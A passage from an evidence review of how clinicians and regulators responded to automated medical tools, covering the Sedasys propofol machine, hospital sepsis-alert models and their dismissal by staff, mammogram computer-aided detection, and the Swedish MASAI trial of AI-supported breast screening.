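The FDA's device centre disagreed with the panel. In February 2010 it told Ethicon that the data did not give reasonable assurance of safety. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved the machine in May, but the FDA issued a formal denial in October. The FDA objected to the deeper-than-intended sedation and to a training programme that nobody had tested on patients' outcomes. In the denial letter, quoted in The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*, it also objected that the trial had not compared Sedasys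 with propofol given by people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon replied that the FDA had approved the trial's design. According to Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, the company also said the FDA had never asked for such a comparison group before the refusal.

Ethicon had a fair complaint about the late demand, but the FDA was right that the comparison mattered. The trial tested the right thing if Sedasys was going to replace midazolam. But Ethicon estimated that the machine would save a single health plan $163 million on colonoscopy and $131 million on upper endoscopy in 2015. That estimate assumed Sedasys would take over 80% of the procedures attended by anaesthesia staff. In those procedures the machine would replace an anaesthesiologist, and nobody had tested that change.

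An independent panel was due to hear Ethicon's appeal on 14 December 2011. Sixteen days before the hearing the company withdrew, as the FDA announced when it cancelled the meeting. The two sides then settled on conditions, and approval followed on 3 May 2013. The main evidence was still the 2007 trial. What had changed was the plan for using the machine:

- Only healthy adults, or those with mild illness, could have it, and only for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy.
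- One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and stay out of the examination.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.
- Ethicon had to run two further studies, which could lead the FDA to lift the requirement for an anaesthesia professional.

### The anaesthesiologists' objections

Becker's ASC's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists three objections that the ASA put to the FDA.

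The ASA argued first that there was too little safety data. The trial gave good evidence that Sedasys was at least as safe as midazolam and an opioid for the common problem of low oxygen, but it was too small to rule out rare disasters. None of the 496 Sedasys patients needed rescue, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 165 (when no events occur, the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of patients). One of the studies the FDA required was therefore to enrol 7,430 patients, enough to show with 99% confidence that anaesthesia staff had to step in no more than once per 1,000.

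On the next issue, the machine's ability to measure oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, the data mostly favoured Ethicon. In laboratory tests, the oxygen sensor was accurate to within 2 percentage points, or 3 if the patient moved or had poor circulation, and the sensors met the relevant standards. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* notes that the monitoring matched the ASA's own guidelines for sedation by non-anaesthesiologists.

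The last objection from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) was that Sedasys could neither prevent nor manage loss of consciousness. The ASA was right about prevention, since some patients did lose consciousness. The machine could respond by stopping the drug and adding oxygen, but it could not open a blocked airway. The ASA says rescue from too-deep sedation requires someone skilled in airway management and advanced life support. Ethicon answered that none of the five patients under general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen, and that all of them completed the procedure. Five patients are few to base a safety case on, and the FDA addressed the objection with training and a nearby anaesthesia professional rather than new data.

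The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure, includes the broader claim that a machine could not match the care and diligence of a trained professional. No study could have tested the claim in that form. The comparison with people trained in anaesthesia that the FDA had asked for would have come closest.

Anaesthesiologists' fees were at stake. When a patient in Toledo asked a friend in the specialty about the machine, the friend replied, "That's going to replace me," according to Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). But the profession was not united. The idea for Sedasys came from an anaesthesiologist, Randy Hickle, as Becker's ASC's *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system* reports, and a society of anaesthesia specialists wrote the training programme. After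 the approval, the ASA set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned to meet Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and the follow-up studies, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*. The profession's objections could be checked in an FDA trial, which suggests that fees were not its only concern.

### In use at a few hospitals

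Sedasys went on general sale in the United States in October 2014, a month after Virginia Mason in Seattle became the first American centre to use it routinely. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, followed the hospital's first 2,677 Sedasys colonoscopy patients. Doctors completed the examination and found polyps about as often as in earlier patients who had received midazolam and fentanyl, and both the procedure and the recovery were shorter. An earlier comparison at the same hospital found that patients spent almost 20% less time in the recovery room (Medical Xpress, *Computer-assisted sedation reduces patient recovery time by almost 20 percent*, 2015). In the trial, patients had recovered from the drug in about half the time. The recovery-room saving is the one that matters to a hospital, because patients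 who wake sooner still have to get dressed, see the doctor and go home.

These studies were not randomised, and the enthusiasts at one hospital may not be typical. Like the trial, they compared Sedasys with the older drugs, so it remained unclear how it compared with an anaesthesiologist.

In May 2015 Ethicon began recalling the Sedasys machine because hospitals had cleaned the control units with disinfectants that damaged the plastic. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, which lists units in Ohio, Rhode Island, Texas and Washington state. Gizmodo's *Robot Anesthesiologists Lose Their Jobs* reports that four hospitals were using the machine by mid-2015. Ethicon announced its withdrawal in March 2016, about 17 months after the launch.

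### Why it failed

AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that the company said it wanted to concentrate on other devices. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* attributes the decision to a wider restructuring of the device business, weak sales and heavy pushback from anaesthesiologists. Restructuring may explain why the company dropped Sedasys in March 2016, but companies seldom cut a product that is selling well, so the poor sales still need explaining.

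Ethicon had argued in 2010 that gastroenterologists in most practice settings lack broad access to anaesthesiologists. Sedasys had most to offer in those settings, but the on-site rule in its label excluded them. Hospitals that already had anaesthesiologists on site could use the machine but needed it less. The rule still allowed some savings, because one anaesthesiologist could cover several rooms. However, the projected savings went to a health plan, while the hospital had to buy the machine and might lose the anaesthesia fees.

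Light sedation is the other strong candidate for why the machine failed. Demand for deep sedation was growing, but Sedasys was approved only for minimal to moderate sedation, and its starting rate was well below what anaesthesia staff commonly use. The doctors in the trial liked it much better than midazolam. By 2015, though, about half of colonoscopy patients were expected to have an anaesthesiologist, and for their doctors the machine was worse than what they already had. A higher dose limit would have put more patients under general anaesthesia, which was the danger the ASA had warned about.

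The anaesthesiologists' campaign probably mattered less than these two factors, and it worked mostly through the label. Their lobbying did not persuade the advisory panel, and the FDA had its own reasons, based on the trial, for wanting an anaesthesia professional nearby. After approval, the on-site rule gave them some local leverage, because no hospital could run the machine without their cooperation. The warning that the ASA defended had also created the market for Sedasys. If the FDA had granted the gastroenterologists' petition, their nurses could have given propofol by hand and hardly anyone would have needed the machine. The same warning later limited that market.

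The follow-up studies might have removed the rule that an anaesthesia professional be nearby, but nobody found out whether that person was necessary. The larger study needed 7,430 patients, which three hospitals as busy as Virginia Mason could have supplied in about a year. The other, on how staff responded to alarms, stopped at 51 of a planned 866 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

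That makes the losses from the resistance hard to estimate. Four years passed between the panel's vote and the approval. Going by the trial, for every 100 colonoscopy patients who would have had Sedasys instead of the older drugs in that time, about 10 had a spell of low oxygen that the machine would have prevented, though most such spells are brief and harmless. The financial savings are more doubtful. Only four hospitals were using the machine in 2015, so it would not have saved billions in 2010 under the same label. Under the looser label that Ethicon wanted, it might have saved a lot, but at a risk that the trial was too small to measure. Deep sedation by an anaesthesiologist also carries risk. Ready (2016), in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*, reports research in which anaesthesia added both risk and cost to the screening.

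### Automated sedation since

Doctors continued to study propofol sedation without an anaesthesiologist after Sedasys was discontinued. By 2018 the Virginia Mason doctors were comparing Sedasys with continuous propofol infusions given by nurses. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non-anesthesiologist-administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2026) covers 454 procedures at one hospital, which were longer and more difficult than a routine colonoscopy. A second doctor and a nurse gave the drug and watched the patient. Gastroenterologists there qualified by attending a lecture from an anaesthesiologist and passing a test, with no minimum number of supervised cases. The hospital's chief of anaesthesiology approved and oversaw the programme.

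Newer software mostly helps the person giving the drug. *Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system*, a randomised trial published in 2022, found that patients woke and recovered sooner and had fewer adverse events overall when sedation staff had help from a system called ENDOANGEL. Bonura, Soriani and colleagues (2026), in *Sedation in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, review such tools as part of a move from fixed drug protocols to sedation fitted to each patient. Machines that control the dose themselves are still at the research stage. In one experiment, described in Science News' *A brain-monitoring device may one day take the guesswork out of anesthesia*, a device that adjusted the drug according to brain activity kept two macaques sedated for 125 minutes.

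## Sepsis alerts that doctors and nurses ignored

Doctors voted against the drug-order computer at Cedars-Sinai, and anaesthesiologists argued against Sedasys before the FDA. Resistance to sepsis-warning software has been much quieter. Doctors and nurses mostly dismissed the warnings or stopped reading them, though some nurses complained in public that their hospitals expected them to act on warnings they thought were wrong.

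### Why hospitals want an early warning

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It kills about 10 million people a year, including 350,000 in the United States, according to UC San Diego Health's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*. The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which work best early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite studies that link each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. At that rate, a patient's 15% risk of dying would rise to 15.6% after one hour's delay and about 17.5% after four.

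Fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many causes, so doctors often cannot tell in time who has sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that sepsis is clear afterwards but often unclear while it is unfolding. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives hospitals another reason to want a warning system.

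### From a patient's record to an alert

Early sepsis alerts followed a fixed rule. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one that appeared whenever a patient had at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of a failing organ. Many hospital patients meet such a rule without having sepsis. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that an early screening process at one hospital produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. Drug-order systems had also caused this alert fatigue, in which staff who see many false warnings start to ignore the true ones too.

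In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's records software. The model combines items from a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and age, into a score from 0 to 100, using fixed weights learned from past patients. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

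Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

### The test at Michigan

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

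For every 1,000 admissions, that works out as follows:

- 66 patients have sepsis.
- The model flags 181 patients. Of these, 22 have sepsis (12%) and 159 do not.
- The model misses 44 patients with sepsis.

Of the 22 patients the alert correctly flagged, about 17 got antibiotics in time anyway. That leaves about 5 whose treatment was late and whom the alert might have helped, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Staff could infer little from the absence of an alert, because 5.4% of the patients without one had sepsis, against 6.6% of all patients.

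Whether it was reasonable to ignore these alerts depends on how long a response takes. E. C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) that following up false alerts could take close to an hour, because a nurse has to call the doctor and both then write a report. His hospital's alerts were not the ones tested at Michigan. But if each flagged patient at Michigan had taken an hour, staff would have spent about 38 hours for each patient whose treatment was late, leaving less time to care for other patients. Even at these odds, a glance at the chart was probably worthwhile because it takes so little time, but a full work-up for every alert almost certainly wasn't.

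Epic's own figures were better partly because it defined sepsis and its onset differently. Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who had already begun treatment could push the score up. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment started. Singh calls Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise but does not say its analysis was wrong. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model.

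### Nurses who were told to act anyway

Nurses had less freedom than doctors to ignore an alert, because hospitals often attached a protocol to it. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described one such case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start fluids. He refused because he saw that she had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. According to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the doctor ordered a slow infusion of fluids instead of dopamine.

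It is unclear whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was right and the protocol was at fault, because it required a treatment in response to the alert that was dangerous for her. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the maker of the alert as unknown, so the case is not evidence against Epic.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, objected to Epic's alerts. One flagged a patient with leukaemia, and Beebe was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the leukaemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, the hospital required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override. She told National Nurses United that the alerts also missed patients: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off." Nurses' unions have since campaigned to protect members from discipline when they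 disregard advice from such systems.

The union that published her complaint has an interest in protecting nurses' jobs. The same magazine argues that hospitals use software to justify having fewer nurses on a shift, and a union official told Indianapolis Business Journal that hospitals want something that can replace nurses. But a sepsis alert adds to nurses' work, and anyone with a hospital's records can check a complaint about false alarms and missed cases. The Michigan figures support Beebe on both points, at least for Epic's first model.

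In 2023 UC Davis began piloting the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, as a union representative, also questioned this device. She asked how quickly nurses should respond to its alerts and whether it worked on different body types, and she says managers had few clear answers. The hospital used the sensor alongside its existing monitors for about a year, then dropped it because its alerts offered no clear advantage.

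### The system that clinicians answered

Clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area did respond to sepsis alerts. The alerts came from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at the university had developed. When TREWS flagged a patient, a doctor or other senior clinician could open a page that listed the reasons and record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. The developers left antibiotics out of the inputs so that a doctor's decision to treat could not raise the score. Before each launch, they met the staff, ran the system in the background and tried it with a few users.

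Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). It flagged 82% of visits that involved sepsis, and about a quarter of its flags were correct. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. TREWS raised fewer alerts than Epic's model at Michigan and a larger share were correct, which probably helps explain why so many clinicians responded. The explanations and the meetings with staff may also have helped, but nobody tested these separately.

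The researchers then compared two groups among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged: those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, and the rest. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with quick confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with quick confirmation and 18% without. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, notes that other differences between the groups could still explain some of the gap, because the clinicians' responses weren't randomised.

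Clinicians at Johns Hopkins decided which alerts to confirm, so the patients being compared may have differed by more than luck, which random assignment would have prevented. A patient who waited more than three hours may have had an overwhelmed care team, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes, and that could affect survival with or without an alert. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss true alerts when patients lacked the usual signs of sepsis or were severely ill in other ways, and such patients may die more often whatever care they receive.

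Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly got antibiotics about 1.85 hours sooner. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, the earlier treatment would cut deaths by roughly 7%, well under half of the 18.7% reduction in the study. Early confirmation may have improved care in other ways, such as closer monitoring, but some of the gap probably comes from differences between the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly and the rest.

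The study did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS, so even if quick confirmation caused all of the reduction, the results would show only that answering a TREWS alert quickly is better than answering it slowly. The evidence is also not external validation, because it came from the people who built the system, including Suchi Saria, who runs the company Bayesian Health.

Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found only three that measured what happened in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival if their doctors had the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment but weaker evidence about its effect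 on deaths, because only about 8 more patients in 100 received antibiotics within the hour.

### Epic's rebuilt model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the fixed weights with a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model in the same tests. When each model's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one.

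In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model at three hospitals around Boston without retraining it locally. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Per 1,000 patient visits (approximate) | Have sepsis | Flagged | Flagged and have sepsis | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
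|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Epic model, Michigan, 2018–19 | 66 | 181 | 22 | 44 | 12% |
| New Epic model, Michigan | 41 | 190 | 25 | 16 | 13% |
| New Epic model, Oregon | 64 | 150 | 38 | 26 | 26% |
| New Epic model, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 85 | 21 | 14 | 25% |
| New Epic model, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 55 | 11 | 7 | 20% |
| New Epic model without retraining, Boston area | 33 | 140 | 20 | 13 | 14.5% |
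| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | 21 | 67 | 17 | 4 | 25% |

The rows use different definitions of sepsis, and the old model's row covers only hospital stays while the others include emergency visits, so small differences between rows mean little. Sepsis is rare enough that even a fairly accurate model flags mostly people who do not have it.

The table overstates how often the new model gave a useful warning. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a useful warning in about 42% of cases there, not 60%.

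The model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and tested it against three standard definitions, which gave between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, 11.4% of flags were right under the definition most common in research, but only 6.8% under the one used to judge hospitals' quality. When they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when sepsis is suspected, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The new model therefore still gets some of its accuracy from patients doctors already worry about, though much less than the old one did.

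Staff see alerts one at a time, and one patient can set off many. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of the alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours cut the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting hides the alert that would have come in time.

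None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations still used the old model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, while 95 used the new version.

### What dismissals can teach

Ignoring sepsis alerts did patients little harm under the old model but can do a good deal under a better one. At Emory, someone who dismissed every alert from the new model would lose advance warning of 21 of every 35 sepsis cases. Yet the four health systems changed nothing in their workflow except which model set off the alerts. A nurse who had sensibly learned to click past the old alerts could not have told from the new alerts themselves that they were about twice as likely to be right.

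A hospital can find out whether its staff are right to dismiss alerts by recording each response and later checking whether the patient had sepsis. TREWS recorded these responses, and clinicians evaluated 28,243 alerts and confirmed 10,644 of them. About half of the patients whose alerts they confirmed turned out to have sepsis, compared with about one in eight of those whose alerts they dismissed. Their judgement added a lot to the alert, but they still dismissed 29% of the true alerts they evaluated. They were more likely to dismiss true alerts in the evening and at night, and when the patient was younger. They were also slower to respond after a day with many alerts. Managers can act on findings like these, for example by adding support on the night shift.

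Complaints can also serve as a safety check if someone follows them up. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the nurses' complaint about volume. Between the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not test whether the extra alerts were correct, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled planned operations.

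A hospital can also count a model's correct and false alerts before any staff see them. UC San Diego ran its own sepsis model silently for nine months while doctors reviewed its successes and errors, according to *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*. The Michigan researchers needed only ordinary hospital records to test Epic's first model, so any large hospital that used it could have run a similar test years earlier. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

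The dismissal rate alone would not show whether staff were right to ignore the alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises earlier studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments, in which between 5.8% and 54% of alerts were correct. Dismissing 90% of alerts would save time for sicker patients at a hospital near the bottom of that range, but leave people with sepsis untreated at one near the top.

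## Mammogram software, accepted as a paid aid and resisted as a replacement

Since 1998, American radiologists (the doctors who interpret medical images) have had software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Nearly all of its marks were false alarms, a worse record than the sepsis alerts that doctors and nurses learned to ignore. Most radiologists used it anyway, and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, paid extra for it. Radiologists' societies have been far more wary of newer software that could read some mammograms in a radiologist's place, although the evidence for it is much stronger.

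### How breast screening works

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls her for more images and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing. The recall rate is the share of screened women the clinic recalls. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read it independently and confer if they disagree. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* reported in 2008 that double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries and had found 4% to 14% more cancers than single reading in several studies, but it also doubles the work. The vast majority of screening mammograms are negative, and breast radiologists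 are scarce in many regions, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026).

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after readers passed the earlier mammogram as normal. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and better reading could catch only some of them at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%).

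The interval cancer rate is still a better test of a reading method than the number of cancers it finds, because screening also finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Finding more of these, which doctors call overdiagnosis, raises the count without helping anyone.

### The aid that Medicare paid for

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas that may be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs a closer look. The FDA approved it for mammograms in 1998. By 2001 radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) gives these figures and puts the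 cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton, a family doctor at the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002, so the team could compare their results before and after. For every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists with CAD recalled 132 women instead of 101, ordered 17.6 biopsies instead of 14.7, and found 4.20 cancers instead of 4.15. At face value, that is one more cancer found for about 620 extra recalls and 58 extra biopsies. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that an editorial called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date and its results surprising and disappointing.

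Only 156 women with cancer in the study had a mammogram read with CAD, too few to settle whether it helped. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be chance or a real gain. The clinics were also new to the tool. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* shows how quickly the argument started. A rival study the next year found that CAD helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls.

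Lehman and colleagues had enough data to address both weaknesses. They used 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, and their false alarm rates hardly differed. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. With CAD, radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still inside the milk ducts and may never spread, but no more invasive cancers.

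The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. They may have missed more cancers with CAD because they were less careful with areas the software had not marked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

They also calculated that if CAD raised detection by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to dismiss two to four marks for every woman, which would probably lead to alert fatigue.

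### Why radiologists accepted it

Some of their reasons were good. In early laboratory studies, CAD marked a high share of the cancers on selected mammograms. It also seemed to offer something like a second reader to practices that could not afford one. Gromet, who led the rival study, said in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that double reading "is not feasible for most practices, due to cost and manpower constraints".

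The harm was also hard to see from inside a clinic. By Fenton's figures, a radiologist who read 2,000 mammograms a year would have ordered about six more biopsies with CAD, an increase nobody would notice without a registry to compare with.

But the timing suggests money mattered more than evidence. Most practices ignored CAD when the FDA approved it and adopted it when Medicare paid more for it. They kept using it after Fenton's study, and in 2012 radiologists used it on 83% of the mammograms in the registries that Lehman's team studied. Part of the growth in use came from the switch from film to digital images, which made CAD easier to run. Radiologists who used CAD also still made the decision and collected the reading fee, so practices gave up nothing by adopting it.

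If professional resistance works as a safety check, radiologists' silence about CAD was a failure of that check, though Lehman, a breast radiologist, was an exception. The call to end Medicare's payments came from Fenton, a family doctor with no income from reading mammograms, in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

### The case against software that reads alone

At an FDA workshop on AI in medical imaging in February 2020, some developers proposed ways to authorise autonomous software, which reports on some images with no radiologist looking at them. The chairs of the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) then wrote to the agency asking it to wait. They argued that such software often does badly on patients and scanners unlike those it was built on, and that nobody had a reliable way to check that it kept working over the years.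 A safe replacement would also have to use context and notice findings that nobody was looking for, as a radiologist does. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, quotes them as saying that the value of human interpretation "cannot currently be replaced".

The objections about scanners and lasting performance are specific, and the societies' letter named evidence that would answer them. *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020) lists tests on data from many sites, labels that state which equipment the software works with, and monitoring after sale. The societies also wanted supervised AI to spread more widely first, so that the FDA could learn from it. That condition is weaker than it looks, because CAD was in wide supervised use for years before anyone showed that it did not help, and showing this required data from cancer registries.

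The letter supported autonomous software for one kind of task, spotting chronic diseases such as emphysema or osteoporosis on scans that patients had for other reasons. Radiologists often see these diseases, but the finding gets buried in the report. This exception fits the safety theory, because a radiologist still reads the scan and a mistake does less harm. It also fits the turf theory, because radiologists would lose no work.

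In October 2025 a maker of radiology AI petitioned the FDA to let companies with one cleared product of certain types sell others without review before sale. RSNA (2026) opposed the petition because AI can fail unnoticed, for example by missing a finding, and because many practices report that products do not perform as expected on their own patients. The American College of Radiology (2026) asked the FDA to set conditions if it agreed, such as requiring makers to take part in an independent national registry. The College gave its own registry as an example, so it had something to gain. It also passed on members' complaint that nobody pays them to test and monitor AI. The complaint concerns safety as well as income, since small practices may well skip unpaid checks.

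In 2026 the American College of Radiology's governing council also approved a guideline on imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which defines a qualified user as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the software. A clinic that followed this definition could never use software in place of a reader, however accurate the software became, so no trial evidence could overcome the objection. The College describes the document as an educational tool, not a fixed rule. Other statements leave more room for replacing readers. A joint statement by several societies in 2024 suggested ways to judge whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use, according to RSNA.

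Radiologists' jobs are less at risk than this might suggest. Writing for the American College of Radiology in 2026, the chair of its board expects demand for imaging to grow at least as fast as the workforce, and calls AI "less a substitute for radiologists than an enhancer" of their work.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on replacing a reader comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång, a breast radiologist at Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity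 comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the change in workload. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for the trial.

| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
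| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists, per 1,000 women (approximate) | 1,120 | 2,000 |

With AI, readings fell by 44% and cancers found rose by 29%. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was the same.

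The main question was whether the AI method let through more interval cancers than two radiologists did. The researchers had decided in advance to accept it if the rate was at most 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower (82 cancers against 93), with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI method passed narrowly. Contrary to the press text published by ecancer, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences all favored AI, but the numbers are small.

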